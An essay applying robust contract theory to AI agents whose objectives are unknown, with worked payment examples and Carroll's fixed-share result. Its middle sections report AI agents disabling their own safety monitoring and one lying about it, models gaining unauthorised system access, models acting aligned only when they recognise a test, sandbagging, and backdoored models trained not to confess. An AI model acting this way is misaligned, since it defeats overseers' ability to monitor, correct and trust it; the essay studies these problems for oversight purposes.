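# Robust contracts for AI agents whose objectives are unknown

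## What do standard contracts assume about the agent?

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party, the principal, can pay another, the agent, to act on its behalf when the two have different interests and different information. A contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets the agent's payment for each result the principal can observe. Economists have applied the theory to employment, the regulation of monopolies, bank lending and the incentives of politicians. Computer scientists now apply it to AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks with little supervision. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes a brand's marketing campaign. Providers usually charge for such work by the amount of text or by subscription, but a contract could tie the charge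 to profit or audience engagement.

In standard contract theory, the principal may not know what the agent will do or which type of agent she has hired, but she knows every possible type and the probability of each. Robust contract theorists assume she knows less and look for contracts that still perform tolerably. A trained AI system is a natural candidate for this approach because its developers shape its goals indirectly, through training, and may be unable to state what those goals are.

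### A firm and its delegate

Suppose a firm hires a delegate for a job that can bring the firm an income of 0, 1 or 7 (the numbers in this example are from Dütting and colleagues). The delegate can do nothing, which costs him nothing and brings in 0. He can work moderately, at a cost to himself of 1, which brings in 1 or 7 with equal probability. Or he can work hard, at a cost of 2, which brings in 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6.

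The firm sees the income but not how hard the delegate works. His effort is a hidden action, and economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. An income of 1 doesn't show whether he worked hard, since a hard worker ends up there one time in six. Gabriel Carroll makes the same point in *Robust Incentives for Effort* about a consultant, who may stumble on a good solution without trying or fail at a hard problem despite trying hard.

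So the firm can pay only by result. Suppose it pays nothing for an income of 0, 1 for an income of 1 and 3 for an income of 7. Moderate work then earns the delegate 2 on average, or 1 after his costs. Hard work earns him 8/3, or 2/3 after costs, so he works moderately and the firm keeps 2. An action is incentive compatible under a contract when the agent does at least as well by taking it as by taking any other. This contract makes moderate work, but not hard work, incentive compatible.

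The firm does better if it pays 3 for an income of 7 and nothing for any other income. Moderate and hard work now both leave the delegate with 1/2. Theorists usually assume that he breaks such ties in the principal's favour, so he works hard, and the firm keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. No permissible contract gives it more. A permissible contract must be one the delegate is willing to take, given that he can always do nothing at no cost. It must also satisfy limited liability, the rule that the agent can never be paid less than a fixed minimum, here zero. Without limited liability, the firm could charge the delegate 4 up front and let him keep all the income. He would work hard and break even, and the firm would have 4 instead of 3.5.

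The 3.5 contract pays only for an income of 7 because that income is the best evidence of hard work. It is 5/3 times as likely after hard work as after moderate work, while an income of 1 is only a third as likely. This is a general lesson of Bengt Holmström's 1979 model. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) explains that the principal should reward results that indicate the agent did the right thing, whether or not the results are good in themselves. A better result can therefore earn lower pay if it is weaker evidence of effort.

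To design such a contract, the firm must know the cost of each way of working and the odds of each income under it. Even a small error can hurt the firm. If hard work costs the delegate 2.01 instead of 2, he switches to moderate work and the firm's payoff drops from 3.5 to 2.5. Carroll observes that actual performance contracts tend to be plain commissions or bonuses, with no likelihood ratios in them, and takes this as a reason to build models in which the principal knows less.

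### What a prior does

The firm may also not know the delegate's costs. This example keeps that problem separate from the hidden action by using a job that is either done or not done, and the firm can tell which afterwards. The job is worth 100 to the firm. Doing it costs the delegate either 20 or 60, and only he knows which. Economists call everything private about an agent that affects his behaviour (his goals, abilities, costs and beliefs) his type. Here the type is a single number, the delegate's cost of doing the job.

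The firm cannot reliably learn the delegate's cost by asking him, because if it promises to pay whatever cost he names, a delegate with a cost of 20 says 60 and keeps the difference. Incentive compatibility thus applies to what agents report as well as to what they do. *Robust Contracting in General Contract Spaces* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Beissner and Horst, 2021) states the two standard conditions: every type must do at least as well by taking part as by staying away, and at least as well by telling the truth as by posing as another type. Screening means offering terms that lead different types to reveal themselves by what they choose, and the simplest way for the firm to screen is to name a price and see who accepts.

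If the firm offers 60, both types accept and it makes 40 for certain. If it offers 20, only the cheap type accepts (again breaking the tie in the firm's favour), and the firm makes 80 or nothing. Other prices are pointless. An offer of 30, for example, attracts the same type as 20 but costs more. Randomising the price does not help either. Carroll's survey cites a 1983 result of Riley and Zeckhauser that a seller who knows the distribution of buyers' values can do no better than one fixed price, and the firm faces the same problem as a buyer.

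The best offer is therefore either 20 or 60, depending on the prior, which is the principal's probability distribution over types. Let p be the probability that the delegate is the cheap type. Offering 20 is worth 80p on average and offering 60 is worth 40, so 20 is the better offer when p is above 1/2 and 60 is better when p is below 1/2. A firm that believes p = 0.8 offers 20 and expects a payoff of 64.

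### How a prior goes wrong

The most obvious way for the firm to go wrong is to have the wrong probabilities. If it believes p = 0.8 and the truth is p = 0.1, it offers 20, nine delegates in ten turn it down, and it averages 8 when an offer of 60 would have earned 40. The error reduces the firm's earnings only when the believed and true values of p lie on opposite sides of 1/2. If the truth is p = 0.6, for example, the offer of 20 averages 48 and is still the right one. A firm that hires often can also correct the error from experience. If it offers 20 to a hundred delegates and ten accept, it learns that p is about 0.1.

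The assumed costs may also be slightly wrong. In an example from Carroll's survey, a seller thinks a buyer values a good at 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The best price is 2, for an expected profit of 4/3. If the middle buyer's value is actually just under 2, he doesn't buy, and the expected profit falls to 2/3. Our firm has the same problem. If the cheap type's cost is 20.5, every type refuses an offer of 20 and the firm gets nothing. Madarász and Prat showed in 2017 that a seller who gives the buyer a small share of her profit loses only a little when her model is slightly wrong, with a loss that grows with the square root of the error. Our firm could offer 21, which covers errors of up to 1 and still has an expected value of 63.2 at p = 0.8.

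The contract can fail when the delegate's type was not on the list. Suppose his cost is 75. He refuses 60 and the firm gets nothing, although a price of 80 would have suited them both. Or suppose he wants the job so he can get access to the firm's customer records and sell them, at a total loss to the firm of 300. He would accept 60 or 20. Cutting the price makes things worse, because at a price of 5 he is the only one who still accepts.

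Evidence does not easily fix this problem. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the prior probability of each type by how well that type fits the evidence, so a type that starts at zero stays at zero. If a hundred delegates in a row refuse 60, which the firm's model rules out, applying the formula means dividing by zero. The firm then has to replace its list of types, and the theory contains no procedure for doing that.

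With human contractors, the list of possible objectives is usually decent, because other firms have hired other contractors and people know roughly what contractors want. There is less evidence about what opaque agents want. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes the behaviour and capabilities of AI systems as by-products of training, and notes that developers discover a system's capabilities afterwards rather than specifying them beforehand. A developer in that position can be wrong about which objectives are possible, as well as how likely each one is.

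### Designing for the worst case

The economist Frank Knight separated risk, where the probabilities are known or calculable, from uncertainty, where they are not. A firm faces risk if it has offered 500 delegates from the same agency 20 each and seen 400 accept, but it faces uncertainty when dealing with the first delegate of a new kind. The Bayesian approach treats the two alike. Zhang and Zhou (2025) describe the traditional assumption that the designer holds beliefs over all sources of uncertainty. She then picks whatever has the highest expected payoff under those beliefs.

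The main alternative does without at least some of the probabilities. The principal decides which cases she considers possible, and this collection is her ambiguity set. She grades each contract by its guarantee, which is her lowest expected payoff over every case in the set. Then she picks the contract with the highest guarantee, a rule known as the max-min criterion. In the example, write u(w, c) for the firm's payoff when it offers w to a delegate whose cost is c, so that u is 100 − w if w is at least c and zero otherwise. With C as the ambiguity set, the guarantee of an offer is

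$$G(w) = \min_{c \in C} u(w, c),$$

and the firm chooses w to make G(w) as large as possible.

| Offer | Payoff if cost is 20 | Payoff if cost is 60 | Payoff if cost is 75 | Guarantee, C = {20, 60} | Guarantee, C = {20, 60, 75} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 75 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

With only the two original types in the set, the firm offers 60 and is guaranteed 40. No contract can guarantee more, because when the delegate's cost is 60 the job creates only 40 more than it costs, and he will not work at a loss.

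The cases in an ambiguity set can also be probability distributions. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues model a principal who holds a set of beliefs about how types are distributed and maximises her lowest expected payoff across them. A firm that is sure only that p lies between 0.6 and 0.9 offers 20, which guarantees it an expected payoff of at least 48. If it knows only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.9, the same offer guarantees 24, so it offers 60 instead. The firm is an ordinary Bayesian if the set contains a single value of p, and it faces the problem in the table if p can be anything from 0 to 1. Most real principals presumably fall between these extremes.

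The principal's guarantee still covers only the types in her set. A guarantee of 40 over {20, 60} fails if the delegate's cost is 75, and if the set includes delegates whose cost exceeds 100, the best guarantee is zero. But she can describe a set by its boundary, so "any cost up to 75" covers many types that she has neither listed nor weighed against each other. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) takes this approach to actions. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, allows for any others, and gets her best guarantee by paying him a fixed share of output. She needs to know some actions because otherwise the agent might be unable to do anything, and no contract could guarantee her a positive payoff.

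### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian will say that a principal can always form a prior, and in effect always does. The firm has to name a price, and if it names 60, it acts as if it believed p to be below 1/2, so it might as well state that belief and examine it. In principle, the firm can also account for types that nobody has thought of by assigning 5% probability to "something else".

I think the trouble starts when the firm tries to use that 5%.

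 To work out an expected payoff it must say what "something else" does. If it means a delegate who costs the firm 300, an offer of 60 is worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 300 = 23, and the firm should hire. If it means one who costs the firm 3,000, the same offer is worth −112, and the firm should keep its door shut. The decision turns on a figure that the firm made up. (A max-min firm has its own difficulty here: once such a delegate is in the ambiguity set, its best guarantee is zero, from hiring nobody.)

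Even with two well-understood types, the best contract can depend on small differences in probability that the principal has no grounds for. If the firm believes p = 0.51, it offers 20 and expects 40.8. If it believes p = 0.49, it offers 60 and expects 40, against 39.2 from offering 20. The firm is unlikely to have evidence that could distinguish these two beliefs, and under either one it is nearly indifferent between the offers. But if the true p is 0.1, offering 20 brings 8 on average, while offering 60 brings 40. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2008) go further in *Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling*, arguing that holding probabilistic beliefs is sometimes neither realistic nor necessarily rational.

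Carroll's survey gives an extreme example from auctions. Two buyers each know their own value for an object, a number between 0 and 1. With probability 1/2 the two values are independent, and with probability 1/2 they are identical. The seller asks both buyers for their values and sells to the one who reports the higher value, at that price. This would normally give buyers a reason to understate their values, but the seller also makes each buyer accept a side bet in which he pays her 1 if the two reports differ and receives 1 if they match. An honest buyer wins the bet half the time and breaks even. A liar's report almost never matches, so he loses 1, which is more than he could save on the price. Both buyers therefore report honestly, and the seller collects the full value of the object on average.

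The mechanism is elegant, but no seller would use it, because she must know the probability that the buyers' values are identical and the buyers must agree with her. If she assumes 0.5 and they believe it is 0.4, each expects to lose 0.2 on the bet, and neither takes part. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, who usually get the credit for the idea, presented it in 1988 as a comment on how economists build models, not as advice to sellers.

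The side bet assumes common knowledge of the probabilities, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson asked his colleagues to rely less on such assumptions. *Robust virtual implementation* (Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano, 2013) opens with the passage in which he did so, which ends: "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality." Economists often take what they now call the Wilson doctrine to mean that a mechanism should not depend on fine details such as the exact distribution of types. Wilson told Carroll that he agreed with this idea in spirit but was surprised to be credited with it. Carroll also warns against equating robustness with simplicity, since some max-min problems have very complicated solutions.

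The best-known answer to Wilson's call is *Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005), which criticized the field for assuming too much common knowledge and used richer sets of types, in which agents with the same preferences can hold different beliefs about one another. Two decades later, Bergemann and Morris, with Andrew Koh, wrote one of the fullest Bayesian treatments of AI agents. In their framework, a type comprises the actions the AI can take, its payoffs, its beliefs about the world and the information it will receive, and the designer has a probability distribution over all of these. This answers the objection that Bayesians must work with short lists of types.

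In most of the worked examples, though, Bergemann and colleagues reduce misalignment to one number, the bias, which is the distance between the action the AI prefers and the one the human would want. The designer's distribution over the bias is her subjective belief about what a training procedure produces, and it is more spread out when the procedure is poorly understood. Even a wide distribution puts definite odds on every bias, and the approach still requires that whatever is wrong with the AI's goals can be measured on a single scale.

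## In what sense is an AI agent's objective unknown to its makers?

At least four things could be called the objective of an AI agent that writes marketing campaigns. Its developer has specified how it should behave, for example that it should write honest advertisements that win the client lasting customers. In training, the developer scored its drafts with some signal, such as marks from human raters, and adjusted the system to produce more of whatever scored well. The trained system acts on some goal, or on a mix of goals and habits. Finally, each client gives it instructions, such as to find 10,000 new subscribers by the end of the month.

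The developer wrote the specification, chose the signal and can read the instructions, but she never wrote down the agent's goal, which largely determines how it will respond to a contract. The goal need not resemble a human desire. In *Friend or Foe*, an economic model of delegating to an AI that may not share its designer's aims, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) ask only whether the system's effective objective differs from the designer's. A system can be misaligned in this sense without being malicious, conscious or deceptive.

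### Why training leaves the goal open

The specification and the signal can differ because a developer can only score what she can measure. Fudenberg and Liang cite a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a health-care algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Cost is a poor guide to illness when some patients get less treatment than others who are equally ill.

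Even a perfect training signal scores only what the system does in training. Suppose one version of the marketing agent aims at lasting customers and another aims to please whoever is marking its work. If the raters mark well, both versions write the same drafts and earn the same marks. By Bayes's rule, the developer should then consider each version as likely after training as before, however many drafts she has marked. If a client who counts only subscriptions later replaces the raters, the version that aims to please will write misleading advertisements and the other will not.

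Large language models are not trained on a single signal that could be examined. As Bergemann and colleagues describe it, developers first reward the model for predicting the next piece of text and then modify the result in fairly complicated ways. They also cite an argument by Goldstein and Lederman (2025) that an AI's preferences depend on its instructions, so an agent told to make a million dollars may have different preferences from the same agent told to tidy a spreadsheet. If so, the client helps set the objective after the developer has finished her work.

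Testing the finished system helps only if the system can't tell a test from real use. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. Its researchers then found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of roughly 8%. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recounts the episode in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and concludes that the tests had been measuring the model's awareness of being tested instead of its alignment. The 8% figure is also uncertain, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem.

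### Searching for a planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how well auditors find hidden objectives by planting one in a model and having an auditor look for it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does this with 56 versions of an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which it had appeared. Many models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team used two methods to train them not to confess.

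The investigator was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched. The team did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool set. With only a chat window, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, with a second model supplying a wide range of openings. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did worse than this, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

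Success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. The text-continuation tool worked in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned it from documents. If the model had learned it from conversations, the tool's advantage was modest, and it largely vanished when the team had also penalised confessions directly.

A developer who audits her own system has a harder job than the investigator, who knew there was a planted behaviour to find. She doesn't know whether there is anything to find, or how it would have got there. Several of the planted behaviours were also more habits than goals. A flattering model flatters in ordinary conversation, and the investigator reliably caught it just by chatting. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might well do better.

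### Conduct that developers cannot explain

Developers also find behavior that nobody planted. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explained how it would disclose such cases, along with six reports from the previous six months. In October it described two more cases, in which agents doing routine coding work had weakened the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had taken ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not weakened them. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

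An over-persistent agent would have wanted to finish the job and treated the monitoring as an obstacle. But the record also fits an agent that tried to obey and misread its instructions, or one that preferred to work unobserved. An honest misreading does not easily explain the false denial, though an agent that reports success out of habit might also have made it. A principal would want a different arrangement in each case. She could penalize the over-persistent agent for cutting corners and give clearer instructions to the one that misread them, but she should deny the agent that prefers to work unobserved any access to the monitoring system.

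Anthropic has been readier to name causes. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, the company blamed its own operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It published this diagnosis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before it had finished analysing the incidents. Even if the diagnosis is right, a principal still can't use it to predict which task a model will pursue too far.

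### Reading goals from the inside

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network's internal computations mean. If they could read a model's goal directly, its developer wouldn't need to infer it from behaviour. Anthropic's team long aimed for a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but in December 2026 Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was the growing number of incidents, because investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another was that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers learn less by reading it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar, earlier move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

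The most direct tool so far translates internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One describes a snapshot of the model's internal activity, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. When the team audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so, though this is evidence of a belief rather than a goal. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, not necessarily true ones, so the team checked its cases by independent methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind but does not yet trust them as its main safeguard.

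In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing and have no goals to find. The title refers to a similar mistake in a 2009 experiment, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotional content of the pictures.

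Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons can help an auditor discover hidden behaviours, partly by letting the auditor compare a model before and after further training. This comparison needs a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared, and a developer whose model picked up a goal during its original training has no useful version of that kind.

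### Do models have preferences at all?

So far I have assumed that the agent has a goal. Researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* raise the possibility that AI systems instead fail by being a "hot mess", taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. A contract can steer an agent with the wrong goal by paying it to do something else, but it has little effect on errors that serve no goal, because those errors don't depend on what the agent is paid.

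Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models do have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them by answering A or B. They repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the two outcomes. Then they tried to fit the answers with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Because a model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way, they gave each outcome x an average utility m<sub>x</sub> and a variance v<sub>x</sub>, so that the chance of choosing x over y is

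$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right).$$

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and their variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. No utility function can represent such preferences. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

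Nobody seems to have chosen these preferences. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The utilities of larger models also resembled one another, even across model families, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data.

Changing the wording is a partial test of whether the questions uncovered stable preferences or helped to create them. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of software-engineering logs. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. But a high correlation across many outcomes can hide changes in the close calls, which contracts often depend on. The firm's delegate, for example, switched from hard to moderate work when the cost of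 hard work rose from 2 to 2.01. The rewordings also kept the forced choice between two outcomes, and GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's if someone asks it outright.

When a model had no strong preference between two outcomes, its answer often depended on the order in which they were presented. GPT-4o tended to choose whichever was labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whichever was labelled B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when they have to pick one. In support, they show that the utility function fits better if they average over both orders, which turns these cases into 50–50 choices. A sceptic could accept the better fit and still doubt that there was any preference to measure. The difference matters to a principal because an indifferent agent will switch for a small bonus, but an agent with no settled ranking of the two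 outcomes may go on choosing by position.

Bergemann and colleagues describe two ways to understand AI preferences. In the literal sense, a preference is whatever training led the system to optimise for, even if nobody can say what that is. The word can also be shorthand for consistent choices. If a system's choices are coherent and stable, an economist can treat it as if it maximised a utility function, without claiming anything about its internal workings. Bergemann and colleagues compare the designer to an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without understanding how bidders' brains produce their choices.

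The shorthand reading is enough for contract theory, but it requires the agent's choices to be coherent. Bergemann and colleagues expect future systems to become more coherent because of the pressure to make them economically valuable. This argument is more convincing for consistency within a task than across tasks. A client will pay for an agent that pursues her campaign steadily, but she has little reason to care whether it ranks kayaks and asteroids consistently.

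### Goals, actions and beliefs

A contract designer may not know an agent's abilities or beliefs any more than its goals. Suppose the marketing campaign brings in 2,000 subscribers instead of 10,000. The client can't tell from that number alone whether the agent was pursuing something else, such as praise for its drafts, was unable to do what was needed, perhaps because it had no access to the client's mailing list, or wrongly believed that customers were waiting for a discount.

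Paying more for each subscriber could redirect an agent with other goals, if it values the pay. Higher pay would not give the agent access to the mailing list, and it might lead an agent with the wrong belief to push the discount harder.

The evidence on AI systems often does not separate these explanations. OpenAI's agents acted on a belief about what their instructions allowed, and their goals may or may not have been harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect test results depended on its recognising the tests. Poor results can mislead too. Researchers have found models that strategically underperform on evaluations, so an apparent lack of ability may result from a goal.

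Robust contract theorists have made the most progress on unknown actions. Carroll's fixed-share result covers them, but it still requires that the agent know what each action leads to and care only about his pay and his costs.

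## Why does not knowing the agent's possible actions favour paying a fixed share?

Suppose a firm hires an agent whose work can bring in 0, 100 or 200. The firm knows of one productive action he can take, which costs him 25 and brings in 0 with probability 1/4, 100 with probability 1/2 and 200 with probability 1/4, for an average of 100. He can also do nothing, which brings in 0 at no cost to him. The firm sees only the income, and limited liability stops it from paying him less than zero.

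If the firm is sure the agent has no other options, it can pay him 100 when income is 200 and nothing otherwise. Working then earns him 25 on average, which just covers his cost, so he works (he again breaks ties in the firm's favour) and the firm keeps 75 on average. No contract can leave the firm more, because the work creates only 75 more than it costs. This firm has no reason to prefer a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output, to a bonus. The two do equally well, since a quarter of the income also averages 25.

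Suppose the agent also has an option the firm hasn't thought of, a costless gamble that brings in 200 one time in a thousand and otherwise nothing. Under the bonus, the gamble earns him 0.1 on average, while working earns him nothing after costs. He therefore gambles, and the firm's average payoff falls from 75 to 0.1. The quarter share fails in the same way, because both contracts leave him so little after the costs of working that he would switch to almost any other option.

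### The model

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll reduces each action to a pair (F, c), where F is a probability distribution over output and c ≥ 0 is the action's cost to the agent. The principal knows the agent can take any action in a set A<sub>0</sub>, and at least one of these actions must produce more on average than it costs. The agent's true set of actions, A, may be any set that contains A<sub>0</sub>. The principal assigns no probabilities to these possible sets.

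The principal first offers a contract w, which assigns a payment w(y) of at least zero to each output y. It can have steps or curves in it, and it can even pay less for more output. The agent knows all of A and chooses the action with the highest average pay minus cost. Output is then drawn from that action's distribution, and the principal keeps y − w(y). Her guarantee is

$$V(w) = \inf_{A \supseteq A_0} \mathbb{E}_F[\,y - w(y)\,],$$

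where F is the distribution of whichever action the agent chooses from A. The infimum is the lowest value that her payoff can reach or come arbitrarily close to. In the example, the bonus of 100 has a guarantee of zero, because the long shot can be as long as one likes.

### What a share guarantees

If the firm instead pays the agent half of the income, the known work earns him 50 − 25 = 25. He will do something else only if it earns him at least 25 after costs. Costs are never negative, so his average pay is at least 25. The firm keeps as much as it pays him, so it also gets at least 25 on average. This holds for any unknown action he prefers to the known work.

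The same steps work for any share α between 0 and 1. Write U for the agent's best payoff from known actions under the contract. Whatever action (F, c) he chooses,

$$\mathbb{E}_F[\alpha y] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_F[\alpha y] - c \;\ge\; U.$$

The first inequality holds because c is not negative, and the second because having more actions to choose from cannot make him worse off. The principal keeps (1 − α)/α for every 1 that the agent receives, so her average payoff is at least

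$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\, U.$$

She can't count on more than this, because the agent might have a costless action with an average output of U/α, or slightly more so that he strictly prefers it. That action pays him U and leaves her (1 − α)/α times U. Under the half share, its average output is 50, and each side gets 25.

### Which share is best

If the firm knows one productive action with average output E and cost c, then U is αE − c, and the guarantee becomes

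$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}(\alpha E - c) = E + c - \alpha E - \frac{c}{\alpha}.$$

A larger share costs the firm more of the output but also raises the agent's payoff from the known action, which is what protects the firm. Setting the derivative −E + c/α² to zero gives the best share, and substituting it back gives the best guarantee:

$$\alpha^* = \sqrt{c/E}, \qquad V^* = \left(\sqrt{E} - \sqrt{c}\right)^2.$$

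With E = 100 and c = 25, the best share is 50% and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25. The best share depends on E and c. If the work cost 4 instead, the best share would be 20% and the guarantee 64. If it cost 36, the best share would be 60% and the guarantee 16.

When the principal knows several productive actions, she should build the contract around the one with the largest √E − √c, which need not be the one that creates the most surplus. Suppose the firm learns that the agent can also bring in an average of 144 at a cost of 64. That action creates a surplus of 80, compared with 75 for the original work, but a contract built around it would guarantee the firm only (12 − 8)² = 16, so the firm should keep the half share. It is harder to guarantee a profit from a costly action because the agent needs more pay before he prefers it to a less costly alternative.

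The half share also works despite small errors about the cost of the known work, which would ruin the bonus of 100. If the cost is really 30 instead of 25, the half share's guarantee only falls from 25 to 20.

### What goes wrong with a bonus

The bonus of 100 was an easy target because it left the agent with nothing to lose. A larger bonus would give him a reason to stay with the known work. Let the firm pay b for an income of 200 and nothing otherwise, so that the work earns him b/4 − 25. A costless gamble that brings in 200 with probability p, and otherwise 0, earns him pb. He prefers the gamble once p exceeds 1/4 − 25/b, and the firm then gets p(200 − b). Its guarantee is therefore

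$$\left(\frac14 - \frac{25}{b}\right)(200 - b) = 75 - \frac{b}{4} - \frac{5000}{b},$$

which is largest when b is the square root of 20,000, or about 141.4. At that bonus the guarantee is about 4.3.

The unknown action that harms the firm is a costless gamble with a 7.3% chance of 200 and a 92.7% chance of nothing. It earns the agent 10.4 on average, the same as it earns from the known work. The firm gets 58.6 only when the gamble succeeds.

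Finding this action is a linear programme, meaning a problem of minimising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) set it up for any contract in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*. The variables are the probability of each output and the action's cost, chosen to make the principal's average payoff as small as possible while still giving the agent at least U. It is enough to consider one extra action, because the agent takes only one. For the bonus of 141.4, the solution puts no probability on an income of 100, because the firm would keep all of it.

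For each contract in the table, the middle column shows what the firm earns if the agent can only work as expected or do nothing, and the last column shows what the firm is guaranteed to earn if the agent may have other options.

| Contract | Firm's payoff with no unknown actions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for an income of 200 | 75 | 0 |
| 141.4 for an income of 200 | 64.6 | 4.3 |
| 25% share | 75 | 0 |
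| 35.4% share | 64.6 | 18.9 |
| 50% share | 50 | 25 |
| 70.7% share | 29.3 | 18.9 |

The half share insures the firm against unknown actions, but if the agent turns out to have no other options, the firm earns 50 when it could have had 75. A firm worried only about the one-in-a-thousand long shot could protect itself with a share of 26%. Working would then earn the agent 1 and the long shot about 0.05, so he would work and the firm would keep 74. The half share makes sense for a firm that wants protection against every unknown action at once and can't say which ones are likely.

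The worst action also depends on the contract. Under the half share, the firm does worst when the agent has a costless action that brings in an average of 50. If the firm knew the agent had that action, it could pay nothing, rely on the agent to break the tie in its favour, and keep all 50. Carroll proves more generally that, unless the best share is zero, a principal who knew the agent's true actions could beat the best guarantee by at least some fixed amount, whatever those actions were.

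### Why no other contract does better

Instead of a share, the firm could pay a bonus at one income, pay small amounts for 100 and large ones for 200, or use any other rule. Carroll proved that some linear contract has a guarantee at least as high as that of every other contract. The theorem applies when the firm picks a single contract without randomizing, though offering the agent a menu of contracts would not help the firm.

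The proof turns any contract into a linear one that guarantees at least as much. On a graph with output on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis, a contract is a set of points, one for each output. An action gives an average output and an average pay, and this pair always lies in the smallest convex shape containing the contract's points. For the bonus of 141.4, the shape is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (200, 141.4).

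The agent never accepts average pay below U, so only the part of the shape at height U or above matters. The principal's payoff is output minus pay, so her worst point, Q, is where the horizontal line at height U meets the shape's left edge. For the bonus, Q is at an output of 14.6 and pay of 10.4, which is the gamble found above.

A straight line through Q that touches the shape without cutting into it gives a new contract, which pays αy + β. The new contract pays at least as much as the old one at every output, so the known actions still earn the agent at least U. Every action he might take now lands exactly on the line, at height U or above. The line's slope α is less than 1, because the contract pays at least zero when output is zero, and at Q it pays less than the output, since the principal still makes a profit there. She therefore keeps more the higher up the line the action lands,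 so she gets at least as much as she did at Q.

The contract αy + β still includes a lump sum β. It can't be negative, because the line is never below the original contract, which pays at least zero when output is zero. Dropping β saves the principal that amount without changing which action the agent prefers, and leaves a fixed share α. Carroll handles separately the corner case in which paying nothing is best.

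For the bonus of 141.4, the line runs from (0, 0) to (200, 141.4), so it pays the agent 70.7% of income. Switching from the bonus to this share raises the pay for an income of 100 from nothing to 70.7. The known work then earns the agent 45.7 instead of 10.4, and the guarantee rises from 4.3 to 18.9. Cutting the share to 50% raises the guarantee further, to 25.

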